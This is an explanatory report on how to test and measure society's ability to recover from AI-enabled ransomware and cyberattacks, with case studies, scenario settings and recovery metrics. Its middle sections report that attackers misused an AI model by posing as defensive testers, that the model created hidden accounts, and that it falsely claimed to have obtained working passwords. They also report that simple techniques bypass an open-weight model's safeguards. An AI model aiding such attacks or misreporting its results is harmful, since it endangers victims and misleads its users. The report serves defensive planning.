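# Measuring How Well Society Can Recover from AI-Enabled Cyberattacks

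## Recovery capacity and the ways it can be tested

Recovery capacity is how quickly and fully a society can restore its essential services after an attack, and for how many victims at once. For a long time, organisations put most of their security effort into keeping intruders out. *Guide for Cybersecurity Event Recovery* (Bartock, Cichonski and colleagues, 2016), published by NIST, the US standards institute, called an exclusive focus on prevention flawed because nobody can stop every attack. It sets out what an organisation needs to restore its services.

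The standard case is ransomware, in which criminals get into an organisation's network, encrypt its files, and demand money for the key. Many gangs copy the data first and threaten to publish it. Attackers who use AI target the same systems, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *New advice to help organisations isolate their vital OT and enabling systems* (2026) lists advanced AI among the factors increasing attackers' capability.

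Two public bodies have released unusually full accounts of their recoveries from cyberattacks. In May 2021 a gang attacked the Health Service Executive (HSE), which runs Ireland's public health services and had 54 acute hospitals, about 4,000 locations and more than 70,000 devices. The HSE took 130 days to restore all its servers. In October 2023 another gang attacked the British Library. *Anatomy of a Crisis* (2026), published by Databarracks, a company that sells recovery services, reports that the library was still restoring systems more than two years later.

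PwC's independent review, *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), found that the HSE had not expected recovery to take anything like 130 days. How can anyone know whether a hospital network, a grid or a country can recover before an attack happens?

### Terms

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Backup | A copy of data, or of a whole system, kept for restoring it later | A tape in a locked store, unplugged from every network |
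| Recovery time objective (RTO) | The time within which an organisation plans to restore a system | A hospital plans to have its laboratory system back within 24 hours |
| Recovery point objective (RPO) | The most data, counted in time, that an organisation accepts losing when it restores from a backup | A clinic that backs up every midnight accepts losing up to a day of appointments |
| Operational technology (OT) | The computers and controllers that run physical processes | The controller that opens and shuts a valve at a waterworks |
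| Isolation | Cutting vital systems off from all other networks while continuing to deliver the service | A water utility disconnects its pump controls from the office network and keeps pumping |
| Trusted rebuild | Restoring systems from sources known to be clean, on the assumption that the attacker altered what was there | Engineers wipe a server and reinstall it from the vendor's original software |

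An organisation can set a recovery time objective (RTO) without ever restoring a system, so an RTO is not evidence that it can recover in that time. Under NIST's 2010 *Contingency Planning Guide for Federal Information Systems*, planners start from the longest outage the organisation can tolerate and set the RTO somewhat shorter, because staff need time afterwards to work through the data that piled up. The guide's worked example has targets of 12 to 36 hours, marked as notional.

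In the strict sense, isolation means disconnecting a system and keeping the service running, which is harder than disconnecting alone. In 2021 the operator of Colonial Pipeline, the largest refined-fuel pipeline in the US, shut down 8,850 km of pipe after a breach of its office IT, and parts of the east coast ran short of fuel for a week. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), which lists that case, asks operators of critical infrastructure to be able to isolate their vital operational technology (OT) for three months while still supplying the public, and expects some of them to struggle. One reason is that OT often depends on services from the office network, which the plant loses when the connection is cut. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) lists logins, backups and the time signal among these services.

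### Five stages of recovery

Recovery from ransomware involves detection, containment, rebuilding, restoring data, and checking systems before reconnecting them, but in practice these steps don't happen in a neat order. Bartock and colleagues describe recovery as a gradient, with different systems at different points at the same time. They expect teams to go backwards sometimes, for instance by taking a key system offline again to repair others.

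Detection is slow because intruders try to stay hidden until they are ready to act. At Ireland's Health Service Executive (HSE), a member of staff opened a malicious Excel file on 18 March 2021, and the attackers then moved around the network for eight weeks, taking over administrator accounts and servers. On 13 May the HSE's antivirus supplier emailed its security team about unhandled threats, but no investigation followed. In the early hours of 14 May, hospitals began reporting encrypted systems. The Irish Comptroller and Auditor General's *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022) puts the time to detection at 57 days, against an average of 207. The comparison makes the HSE's detection look slightly better than it was, because the attackers revealed the intrusion themselves by encrypting the systems.

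Even a prompt alert may not stop an attack. The British Library's review of the attack on its systems, *Learning Lessons from the Cyber-Attack* (2024), records that monitoring software blocked suspicious activity within an hour of the first known intrusion. The security manager extended the block and ran a scan, which found nothing. Colleagues searched the logs, found nothing obviously malicious, reset a password and unblocked the account. Two days later the attackers encrypted or destroyed much of the library's server estate.

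Containment means stopping an attack from spreading. The HSE did this within hours by switching off all its IT and disconnecting the national health network from the internet. Staff lost patient records, laboratory systems, email and networked phones, and went back to pen and paper. The technology news site The Stack reported that 31 of the 54 acute hospitals cancelled services, including surgery and radiotherapy. The shutdown stopped the attack but also much of the service, so it does not count as isolation in the sense above.

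Finding out how far the intruders got takes longer. Before recovery starts in earnest, Bartock and colleagues want investigators to have a basic idea of what the attacker is after and high confidence about how the attacker keeps getting in. If repair begins too early, the attacker may notice and change tactics. A ransom deadline may not leave time for this, and then the team has to work from incomplete information. The HSE moved from response to recovery on 22 May, eight days after the attack.

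The next step is to rebuild systems in the right order. The identity system, the directory that holds everyone's accounts and controls who can log on, usually has to be restored before other systems can run. The HSE restored its directory within days, but its teams had no prepared list of which clinical systems to restore first, so they could not begin with the most urgent work.

The attackers who hit the British Library destroyed servers to hinder recovery, so the library had good copies of its digital collections but nothing to restore them onto. It began rebuilding its infrastructure in December 2023 and, as of March 2024, expected to finish that part in mid-April. Much of its old software could not be restored, because vendors no longer supported it or it would not run on modern, secure servers. The library blamed the length of its recovery mainly on these ageing systems.

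To restore data, a team first has to find a copy that the attackers did not reach. The British Library did not confirm that it had usable backups until December, more than a month after the attack. The team then has to choose which date to restore from. In the fictional ransomware case that Bartock and colleagues work through, the team establishes when the infection happened and picks backups accordingly. The longer the intruders were inside, the more data is lost by going back to a copy from before they got in. Had the HSE insisted on copies of every system from before 18 March, it would have given up eight weeks of records, whatever its recovery point objective (RPO).

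On 20 May the attackers published a link to a decryption key, and the HSE's contractor confirmed the next day that it worked. Even so, the HSE had decrypted only about 47% of its servers by 14 June. By 21 September it had recovered all of them, along with 1,075 of its 1,087 applications. The HSE copied its backups to offline tape only periodically, so PwC thought it highly likely that, without the key, the HSE would have lost significant data and taken considerably longer to recover. The 130-day recovery time therefore depended on the attackers' help.

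People in a hurry are most tempted to skip the last stage, checking before reconnection. In the fictional case, security staff and outside experts look for traces of the attacker on each restored machine and confirm that it works before letting it back onto the network. Monitoring continues afterwards. The British Library had to validate every dataset separately, and it saw a risk that the wish to return to normal quickly would undermine the security changes it needed. Nextgov's *Building government resilience in an era of AI-driven cyberattacks* (2026) warns of systems "restored only to be re-encrypted the next day." Its writer works at Rubrik, which sells backup products, and the article gives no actual case, but the mechanism is plausible.

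### Why an attack differs from a fire

Organisations planned for fires, floods and broken disks long before they planned for ransomware, and many of the methods carry over. But once a fire is out, the machines it did not reach are as trustworthy as they were before, and backups in another building are intact. After a ransomware attack, the remaining machines and backups may also be compromised.

An intruder may still have access after an organisation recovers from an attack. Bartock and colleagues give the example of an organisation that restores its directory while the attacker still controls an account that manages it. A forgotten administrator account or a compromised management tool is enough to leave the attacker in place. The British Library never established for certain how its attackers got in. For cases like that, the Australian Cyber Security Centre wants operators to be able to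 rebuild vital systems completely from offline copies that they have tested and know to be good. In the US, the federal cybersecurity agency CISA's non-binding advice to operators is to plan as if attackers may already have a foothold in their OT and outside vendors and telecoms may be unreliable, according to Crowell & Moring's *CISA’s “CI Fortify” Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026), a law firm's briefing.

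Attackers target backups as well as the systems they protect. Organizations often guard against hardware faults by continuously mirroring one machine to another. This works well when a disk fails, but when ransomware encrypts a file, the mirror copies the encrypted version within seconds. An attacker with administrator rights can also delete older versions.

Attacked systems are also often attacked again, as Bartock and colleagues note. The British Library listed a higher risk of further attacks among the consequences of the one it suffered, partly because the disruption of rebuilding gives attackers an opening. An attacker can also hit many victims at once. The Australian Cyber Security Centre expects operators in a crisis to compete for the same vendors and incident responders, so a support contract that would be adequate after a fire at one site may help much less when many sites are attacked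 together.

A team that switches off a server and times its return measures recovery from a fault. This is useful, but the measurement does not include the time needed to find an intruder, locate a clean backup and check systems before reconnecting them. Work of that kind took up much of the recovery time at the HSE and the British Library.

### Four sources of evidence

Written plans are the most common evidence and the easiest to obtain. A good plan lists who may activate it, who does the work, in what order systems come back and where the offline copies are. It can show that somebody has thought about these things, but not that the stated recovery times are achievable. An assessor can probably learn more from a missing plan than from an existing one. According to The Stack's report on PwC's review, the HSE had no documented recovery plan for widespread ransomware except for its directory,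 which was back within days. This is weak evidence that the plan helped, because teams restore the directory first anyway. Bartock and colleagues suggest asking the people who would do the restoring whether they have the tools and training to meet the times in the plan.

Exercises put people through a scenario. In a tabletop exercise, participants talk through their response without touching any system. Bartock and colleagues recommend that one member of each team play the attacker and put realistic obstacles in the way. Exercises are good at exposing problems such as confusion over who decides what, or a phone list stored only on the network that has gone down. They don't produce recovery times, because participants don't restore any systems.

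Past incidents show how long recovery takes against real attackers, with tired staff and missing spare parts. They are the only evidence that includes all the conditions of a real attack, but they are few, and luck plays a large part in each. The HSE, for example, received a decryption key, and PwC judged that its attackers used well-known techniques and that a more sophisticated attack could have done far more clinical harm. Recovery times are also hard to compare. The state auditor set the HSE's 130 days of restoration beside an average of 70, but an entire national health service is not a typical victim, and Bartock and colleagues warn that comparing recovery figures between organisations can mislead.

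Failure injection means deliberately disabling part of a system, under control, to observe how it fails and recovers. *Designing for Chaos Leads to Resiliency* (Rotner and Yetto, 2021), a paper for the US research organisation MITRE, borrows an analogy from Netflix, in which you puncture a tyre in your own driveway every Sunday and practise changing it, so that you can be sure of doing it on a motorway at night in the rain. Netflix practised with a program that shut down its servers at random. Engineers call this chaos engineering when they run the trials as experiments, with a stated hypothesis and limits on harm. Organisations often prefer exercises because a live test can disrupt operations, but Bartock and colleagues think it much better to meet an unexpected problem during a test, when people are free to deal with it. Of the four sources, only failure injection gives a measured recovery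 time before an attack. That time applies only to the part the testers disabled, and they may have disabled too little. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends periodic tests that isolate all vital systems, because testing only one or a few may not reveal every dependency.

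## Setting the attack scenario: what AI changes for recovery

Before testers disable anything, they need a scenario. A cyberattack scenario has five settings: how many organisations are down at once, how long the attackers had between getting in and doing damage, how soon attackers start using a software flaw after it becomes public, how likely they are to also disable the backups and the identity system, and how likely they are to attack again during repairs.

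AI probably affects all five, but nobody can yet say by how much. *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (June 2026), a rapid review by US experts for the National Academies, looked at which metrics could track AI-related cyber risk. It found no widely accepted way to evaluate what AI systems can do in attack or defence, or to follow how those abilities change. The experts still expect AI to favour attackers in the near term. AI can make it much faster to find flaws and write exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw), but not to coordinate teams or repair systems without breaking them. Most recovery work is coordination and careful repair, so it is reasonable to start by assuming that AI shortens attacks much more than it shortens recoveries.

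### What attackers have done and what models can do

The most detailed account of an AI-run attack is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In September 2025 the company detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its Claude models to try to break into roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group got into a handful of them. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people picked the targets and approved the main steps.

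Anthropic's timings matter more for a scenario than the percentage. In one example, the AI worked for one to four hours to find a flaw and get in, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes. In another, the AI took two to six hours to search and copy a database, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes. At the slow end, the two steps together take half an hour of human time per victim, so one operator could handle about sixteen victims in an eight-hour day. The real number was surely lower, because Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, and the operators had to check its results. The group was stealing information and had no reason to shut anything down, so the case provides evidence about speed and scale but little about damage.

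On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and limited access to a few major technology companies, according to *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a briefing from the think tank IAPS. The aim was to let defenders fix their software first. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and put the model about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. Most of those benchmarks measure whether a model can build an exploit.

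The evidence on finding new flaws was less clear. Serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May, but Anthropic had committed up to $100 million of free usage to the search, and that extra spending may explain much of the rise. The maintainers of curl, one of the world's most heavily audited pieces of software, got one minor flaw and four false alarms from the model.

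The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests something closer to a whole attack. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, includes a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack route through it has 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of its simulated networks. These networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. A model that completes one can carry out the steps of an attack, but its speed doesn't reliably indicate how fast it would be in a defended network.

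### The open-weight lag as a preparation window

Restricting access to a model gives defenders time until anyone can download a comparable one. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so users can run and modify the models privately, and nobody can withdraw the copies afterwards. AISI describes the lag between closed and open-weight models as preparation time for defenders.

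AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, performed about as well on cyber tasks in June 2026 as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the lag for the successor, GLM-5.3, at six to seven months on Epoch AI's index. The two estimates use different tests, so the gap didn't necessarily widen. The lag in general ability is shorter, at 93 days for the best open-weight model on 3 December, according to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

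Restricting Mythos Preview delayed the spread of similar abilities by a little under six months. On 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that models with similar abilities had arrived, and that simple techniques got around GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. They work at Anthropic, a competitor of GLM-5.3's developer, Zhipu, but they also cite an assessment by NIST's AI centre, CAISI, which rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Cost is not much of a barrier either. In AISI's tests, a long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with the older closed models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did not get as far.

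The lag gives test planners a deadline. Whatever the best closed models can do in December 2026 will probably be possible with a downloaded model by June or July 2027, and perhaps by April. In that time an organisation has to run a test, fix what failed and run it again. Yearly testing is too slow, since if a jump in ability comes just after one test, the next could be almost a year away. It seems sensible to run the first test within about two months of such a jump and keep the remaining time for repairs.

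Even so, the window protects less than it may appear to. The group that Anthropic caught in 2025 used a closed model by presenting the work as defensive testing, so attackers with similar skill don't have to wait for an open-weight release. The values also go out of date. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber task a model can complete had been doubling every 4.7 months, down from 8 months in its November 2025 estimate, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Planners should probably revisit the extreme values in particular at least twice a year.

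### Values for the five settings

| Setting | Mild | Severe | Extreme | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victims at once | 1 organisation | 40 organisations that share a supplier | 400 organisations in several sectors | Mild and severe: past attacks. Extreme: judgement |
| Entry to damage | 8 weeks | 2 days | 3 hours | Mild and severe: past attacks. Extreme: judgement, from timings of AI-run theft |
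| Disclosure of a flaw to its exploitation | 60 days | 5 days | 0 days; the exploit exists before users have the fix | Observed averages for mild and severe; observed cases and a controlled test for extreme |
| Backups and identity system hit too | 1 in 4 | 3 in 4 | Certain | Evidence that it happens; the rates are judgement |
| Re-attack during recovery | 1 in 10 | 1 in 2 | Certain | Evidence that it happens; the rates are judgement |

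The severe value for the number of victims at once comes from a case in October 2026. *Supply chain attack lets ransomware group inside 40+ shipping companies* (Cimpanu, 2026) describes how a gang called n0n broke into a maritime IT provider and, through it, into more than 40 port authorities and shipping companies. The gang listed them all on its leak site on 12 October and gave them a week to pay. The figure counts organisations the gang entered, some of which may have kept operating. The extreme value is ten times the severe one. It is a guess, but a plausible one, because the SolarWinds breach reached roughly 18,000 customers through one software supplier (Raieste, Grünberg and colleagues, 2026, *National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI*). The SolarWinds attackers compromised nine US federal agencies.

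A single hospital or water company can't test an attack on 40 victims at once, but it can test its own recovery with the reduced outside help that such an attack would cause. In a mild test, the vendor's engineers come the same day. In a severe test, they come after a few days, and in an extreme one, the staff have to manage without them. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that incident responders were already strained after a run of critical flaws nicknamed "Black October", although Lambert took the strain as a sign that the system was working.

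The time from entry to damage is the one setting where "mild" can mislead. The eight-week interval comes from the attack on the HSE and the two-day interval from the attack on the British Library. A shorter interval is worse for detection and containment because defenders have less time to isolate systems, but a longer one is worse for data because a clean backup has to predate the break-in. Testers should therefore include one run in which the newest trustworthy backup is eight weeks old, whatever other settings they choose.

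The extreme value of three hours is the sum of the fastest times in Anthropic's two examples. It assumes that an AI-run attack would take about as long to encrypt systems as to steal data from them, which is plausible but unproven. Because an attack this short could begin and end within one night shift, a realistic test would start at two in the morning without warning and measure how long the people on duty take to reach someone with the authority to disconnect the network.

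According to Mandiant reports cited by Raieste and colleagues, an Estonian working group from government, business and academia, the average time from disclosure of a vulnerability to its exploitation fell from around two months in 2018–19 to five days in 2023, with attackers sometimes ready before disclosure. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, November 2026) showed how AI could make it common for attackers to be ready before disclosure. In a controlled test, GLM-5.3 used security fixes for Firefox that were already public but hadn't reached users to build working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

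The time attackers need to exploit a newly public flaw affects recovery because a team often rebuilds from a clean copy that is months old and contains every flaw made public since. If attackers need 60 days, the team can reconnect a server and patch it that week. If they need five, the team has to patch before reconnecting, and the measured recovery time should include that work. If they need zero days, there is no patch to install yet, so the service has to run in isolation or without the vulnerable part until one arrives.

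The devices that organisations use for isolation are a weak point. Raieste and colleagues report that around half of the previously unknown flaws that attackers exploited in 2025 were in business technology, with security and networking equipment at the edge of the network having the largest share. Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reports 24 compromised firewalls after attackers used a newly disclosed flaw against targets in four countries. A test in which staff isolate a plant by changing firewall rules assumes that they still control the firewall. In the severe and extreme cases, staff should have to isolate the plant another way, such as by pulling cables.

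There is evidence that AI helps attackers go after logins, but none here about AI and backups. Claude collected passwords and certificates for the group Anthropic caught, tested which systems they opened, and in one case created a hidden account for later use. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026) reports that in October 2026 attackers took password data and the secrets behind login codes from a European government body, with signs of agentic AI use. These cases don't show how often such attacks happen. Backups and identity systems belong in one setting because the same administrator accounts often control both. Multiplying their probabilities as if they were independent would make the combined loss look much rarer than it is.

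If the likelihood of losing the directory is three in four, the team can start three out of four test runs with no directory and only its offline copies. Few organisations can afford four live runs. An organisation that can do only one should assume the directory is lost, because a team that can rebuild in that case can also rebuild when the directory survives.

One reason to expect a re-attack is that AI-run attacks are easy to resume. Claude kept structured notes on the passwords it had stolen and the systems it had found, which let operators resume after interruptions, and Anthropic saw evidence that the group had passed its access on to other teams. Rebuilding a system may not close the way in. The Hacker News' *Attacker Tried to Exploit Alpine Linux’s GitLab via CVSS 10.0 Flaw* (2026) reports that Alpine Linux, a free operating system project, rebuilt a code-hosting server after an attempted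 exploit and found that upgrading only the main program had left a flaw in the software underneath. To test for this, one person can play the returning attacker, using a single leftover account on a day the team isn't told in advance.

The rates for both likelihood settings are the least certain numbers in the table. Planners could improve them by asking several people who have worked on real incidents for estimates and recording how much they disagree. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) used a more formal version of this approach to estimate nine models of AI-enabled attack. It ran a Delphi study, in which experts give estimates, see one another's, and revise their own. The paper describes its results as tentative.

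Five settings with three values each give 243 possible scenarios, which is too many to run. Many are unlikely because the settings are correlated. When an exploit exists before the fix, many victims tend to be hit at once, and attackers who control the identity system can return more easily. The full severe column is a sensible default for a first test, and the eight-week-old backup is the most useful variation to add.

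### If the sceptics are right

Sceptics can reasonably argue that AI has changed less than the announcements suggest. According to Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026), fears that Mythos Preview would supercharge hacking looked overstated by May 2026, a month after its launch. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026), drawing on early users of the strongest models, reported that much still depends on people directing the systems and checking their output. In an expert survey by the think tank IST, covered by Cybersecurity Dive, respondents strongly doubted that current AI could be trusted to act independently, but 57% thought AI was helping attackers more than defenders in the near term.

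Ransomware gangs also don't need clever exploits. One malicious file was enough at the HSE, and a stolen password works just as well. The AI-enabled attacks in the public accounts above were thefts of data and logins, not outages.

Some of this is out of date, because the articles from May predate GLM-5.3, the Firefox test and the October attacks. The point about ordinary methods has held up better. It is also more useful for choosing a scenario, because it helps separate the values that depend on AI from those that don't.

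If the sceptics are right, the three-hour attack is the value that would change most. It is based almost entirely on what AI did in one campaign, and could go back to about a day. Four hundred victims at once would become less likely, though SolarWinds showed that an attack can spread that far through a shared supplier without AI. Exploits that exist before the fix would stay in the table as a rare event, since Mandiant was already seeing them by 2023. The two likelihood settings would hardly change, and if stolen passwords are the main way in, there is more reason to assume a compromised identity system.

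The severe column would stay as it is. Its five-day figure dates from 2023, its two-day figure comes from an attack in the same year, and its 40 victims shared a supplier, whether or not the gang used AI. Doubting the claims about AI is therefore no reason for an organisation to put off the severe test. The disagreement affects how much to spend preparing for the extreme test, and how soon.

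## Choosing what to measure

Once testers have a scenario, they have to decide what to time. They should start with what people outside the organisation receive, even though IT teams already keep records of the machines. Nobody could work out from the HSE's count of decrypted servers how many patients were able to get a scan on a given day. A service can also stop while its equipment still works, as when Colonial's operator shut down a working pipeline after attackers hit its billing systems.

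### Naming the service

UK financial regulators have set out in the most detail what to measure. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, defines an important business service in its *Operational resilience* rules (2022) as one that delivers a specific outcome to an identifiable user outside the firm. Payroll doesn't qualify because its users are the firm's own staff. "Mortgages" doesn't qualify either, because it covers many services and activities. The regulator expects each firm to keep a fairly short list of these services and review it at least once a year.

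The firm considers internal systems when it traces the chain of activities behind each service. In the regulator's example, a bank executes trades for clients, but its risk department has to clear each trade. The chain therefore includes the clearance process and the people and systems that run it, but not the rest of the risk department.

The same approach works outside banking. A hospital would define a service as "urgent blood results reach the ward" rather than "laboratory IT". That service depends on the analyser, the laboratory's software, the login directory and the hospital network. A useful check is whether a user could tell that the service had stopped without asking the IT department.

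### Setting the minimum and the tolerance

A service rarely has to return in full to prevent the worst harm. Its minimum viable service is the lowest level that still prevents serious harm to the people who depend on it. If a laboratory runs 2,000 tests on a normal day and 600 of them are urgent, its minimum is those 600 urgent tests. The minimum should not be recorded as "30% of capacity", because a laboratory that ran 600 routine cholesterol checks would also meet it. A minimum has to name the users or tasks that come first, and in the laboratory's case doctors are better placed to choose them than the IT department.

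An impact tolerance is the longest or deepest disruption to a service that would not cause intolerable harm. The Prudential Regulation Authority requires every tolerance to include a time limit, which firms can combine with other measures, such as a percentage of normal capacity. To find the limit, a firm can ask whether losing the service for a given period would cause serious harm, and try longer periods until the answer is yes. A firm that expects a risk to UK financial stability after five days would set its tolerance at no more than five days.

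When setting a tolerance, firms leave out the cause and probability of the disruption, since customers who can't get their money are in the same trouble after a fire as after an attack. They also have to allow for busy times, so a tolerance that is acceptable only on a quiet Sunday is too long. Related services matter too, because losing a bank's app is worse if its branches and cash machines are also down.

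Recovery time objectives (RTOs) should be set after the tolerance. If the laboratory can't go below 600 urgent tests for more than 12 hours, its directory, software and network have to be restored within 12 hours in total, and each RTO has to fit within that limit. An IT department that sets RTOs first, one system at a time, can meet all of them and still exceed the tolerance.

How long a disruption can be tolerated also depends on whose harm counts. The Prudential Regulation Authority considers harm to the firm, its policyholders and the financial system. *Operational resilience*, by the accountancy firm Forvis Mazars, says the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which protects customers, also counts intolerable harm to one or more of a firm's clients. A bank can therefore have two tolerances for the same service, and a test should use the shorter one.

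### One deadline for payments

In March 2021, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which oversees the stability of the UK financial system, set a tolerance for critical payments. The system should be able to complete each payment by the end of the day it is due (the value date). Anyone with the payment records can check whether that happened. On 14 August 2023, a technical fault disrupted the Bank's own settlement service for six hours. Every payment still went through by the end of the day, so the disruption stayed within the tolerance, according to the Bank's *Real-Time Gross Settlement (RTGS) system and CHAPS Annual Report 2022/23*.

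The committee revised the tolerance in 2023, after a stress test with corrupted payment data. According to the Bank of England's *FPC Summary and Record March 2023* (2023), the test found cases where meeting the deadline would be impossible or would do more damage than missing it. The committee kept the deadline but told firms to prepare and test other ways of limiting harm in such cases. The Bank of England's *Operational resilience of the financial sector* gives the example of a bank offering a customer an overdraft so that they can keep shopping while a payment is stuck. The committee also extended the tolerance to all kinds of disruption.

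A tester therefore needs to record whether payments met the deadline and, if they didn't, what customers could still do. The revision also gives slow teams an excuse, because they can claim they missed the deadline to be careful. It would help to write down before the test what would justify delaying payments, such as staff being unable to confirm that account balances are correct.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2024) identifies three vital services, but the committee has set a tolerance for only one of them. It has none for channelling savings into lending and investment or for insuring against risk, and in July 2026 it was still considering whether to add more. Some firms have, on their own initiative, looked beyond duration. Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE, FCA and PRA joint publication* (2025) reports that the most mature also consider the value and volume of business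 affected, the critical activities and the end users.

### A list of functions for a state

Raieste and colleagues, the Estonian working group, want a country to define in law a "Minimum Viable State", a capped list of functions it cannot lose for an hour. A function qualifies only if losing it would, within minutes or hours, directly threaten something like life, public order or financial settlement, and only if it has no acceptable degraded mode. Their examples include population registers, control of the electric grid and water, emergency lines and core payment systems. Services that can run degraded for hours or days, such as tax, customs and ports, would form the tier below and have published recovery targets. The wider economy would get a basic security standard.

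The cap is probably the most valuable part, because every ministry has reasons to call its own service vital. But the proposal is too vague to test. The tolerance for the whole top tier is "minutes", with no number and no service level. The group also wants a rehearsed fallback for every function in the tier, and accepts paper as one option. If a hospital can work on paper for two days, it is unclear whether it belongs in that tier. One solution could be to set a minimum service level for each function and require its fallback to meet it.

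Neither model limits how many people may go without a service. The US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) sets such a limit in its *Strategy for Cyber-Physical Resilience* (2024). One of its goals is that no more than 50,000 people should be without a service such as water or electricity for more than 7 days, though the figures are only an illustration. A complete target would specify the service, the minimum level of service, how many people may fall below that level, and for how long. For example, a water company might decide that no more than 5,000 people may get less than 15 litres of safe water a day for longer than 48 hours.

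### Defining and recording the metrics

Time to minimum viable service runs from the moment the service drops below its minimum until it has been back at or above that minimum for a fixed period, such as 24 hours. Without the fixed period, a team could record a recovery for a system that it has to take down again the next morning. If a fallback keeps the service above its minimum throughout, the time is zero, which counts as a success. Time to minimum viable service is the figure to compare with the impact tolerance. The best evidence is an hourly record of what users received (payments completed, results delivered, calls answered), kept by someone outside the recovery team. The record should be stored outside the network under test.

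Time to full service runs from the first drop below normal until the service is back to normal and staff have cleared the backlog. A hospital that treats its usual number of patients but still has three months of postponed operations isn't back to full service. Testers have to define "normal" beforehand, for example as the average of the same weekday over the previous four weeks. The record should list anything that never returns as lost, like the old software that the British Library could not restore.

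Time to trusted rebuild is the time from the order to rebuild until every system the service depends on is running from sources known to be clean and has passed its checks. It can be much longer than the time to minimum viable service, because staff may be serving people on paper or borrowed equipment before the rebuild is finished. Decrypting a server in place doesn't count, because anything the attacker left on it is still there. For each system, the record should show the source of the software, who checked it and when.

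The share of data recovered is the number of correct records after the restore, divided by the number that existed when the attack hit. Testers can plant dummy records at known times and look for them afterwards. The percentage alone can mislead. If a clinic has ten years of records and adds to them at a steady rate, restoring an eight-week-old backup recovers 98.5% of them, but the missing 1.5% belongs to the patients it is treating now. Reports should give the age of the newest trustworthy copy alongside the percentage, so readers can compare it with the recovery point objective (RPO).

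Days in isolation, when the service's own computers still work, need to be counted separately from days by hand, when the automation is off too. Each count ends when the service falls below its minimum. If the test ends first, the result is "at least" that many days, so even a successful one-day test shows only "at least one day", far short of the three months that the Australian Cyber Security Centre asks for. Staff can get closer without a three-month test by working out what would run out first, such as treatment chemicals, fuel, or software licences that have to renew online. The service may also run out of skilled people. The Estonian Information System Authority's *In the worst case, we could be without electricity for days* reports that an exercise underlined the need to be able to restore the power system while digital controls are down, and that this takes people with the necessary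 know-how.

Restoration throughput is the number of organisations or sites that the available people and equipment can restore per unit of time. Suppose a region has four recovery teams that each take five days to restore a site, for a throughput of 0.8 sites a day. In the severe scenario, with 40 sites hit at once, the last site is restored after 50 days and the average site after 27.5 days. A test at a single site would have shown only the five days. To measure throughput, testers have to restore several sites at once with shared staff, because the teams may all need the same few specialists.

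### Lost service-days

All these times leave out how bad the service was in the meantime. Lost service-days add that up:

lost service-days = Σ (1 − s) × d

The service level in each period, s, ranges from 0 (no service) to 1 (normal service), and d is the length of that period in days. Suppose two operators with the same number of customers are attacked. Operator A runs at 40% for 2 days, then at 70% for 10 days, and then returns to normal. Operator B provides no service for 6 days and is then fully restored.

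| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Time to full service | 12 days | 6 days |
| Lost service-days | 2 × 0.6 + 10 × 0.3 = 4.2 | 6 × 1 = 6.0 |
| Time to a minimum of 60% | 2 days | 6 days |
| Service-days lost below that minimum | 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 | 6 × 0.6 = 3.6 |

B recovers in half the time but does more harm, so a regulator who measured only the time to full service would wrongly rank B higher.

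The formula assumes that harm is proportional to the missing service, which is often untrue. Ten days at 90% and one day at zero both come to one lost service-day, but a day without any water is much worse than ten days of slightly low pressure. The last row of the table corrects for this by counting only the shortfall below the minimum, which is nine times as large for B as for A. The comparison depends heavily on the minimum chosen. At a minimum of 80%, A's customers are below it for 12 days and B's for 6, so A's recovery could be more harmful if anything below 80% is dangerous.

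The unit of service also changes the result. The six-hour settlement fault of August 2023 caused a loss of at least a quarter of a service-day if measured in hours, but no loss if measured by whether payments went through on the day they were due. The Bank's tolerance uses the due date because late payments harm customers, and testers of other services should look for an equivalent. To compare sites of different sizes, they can multiply lost service-days by the number of people each site serves.

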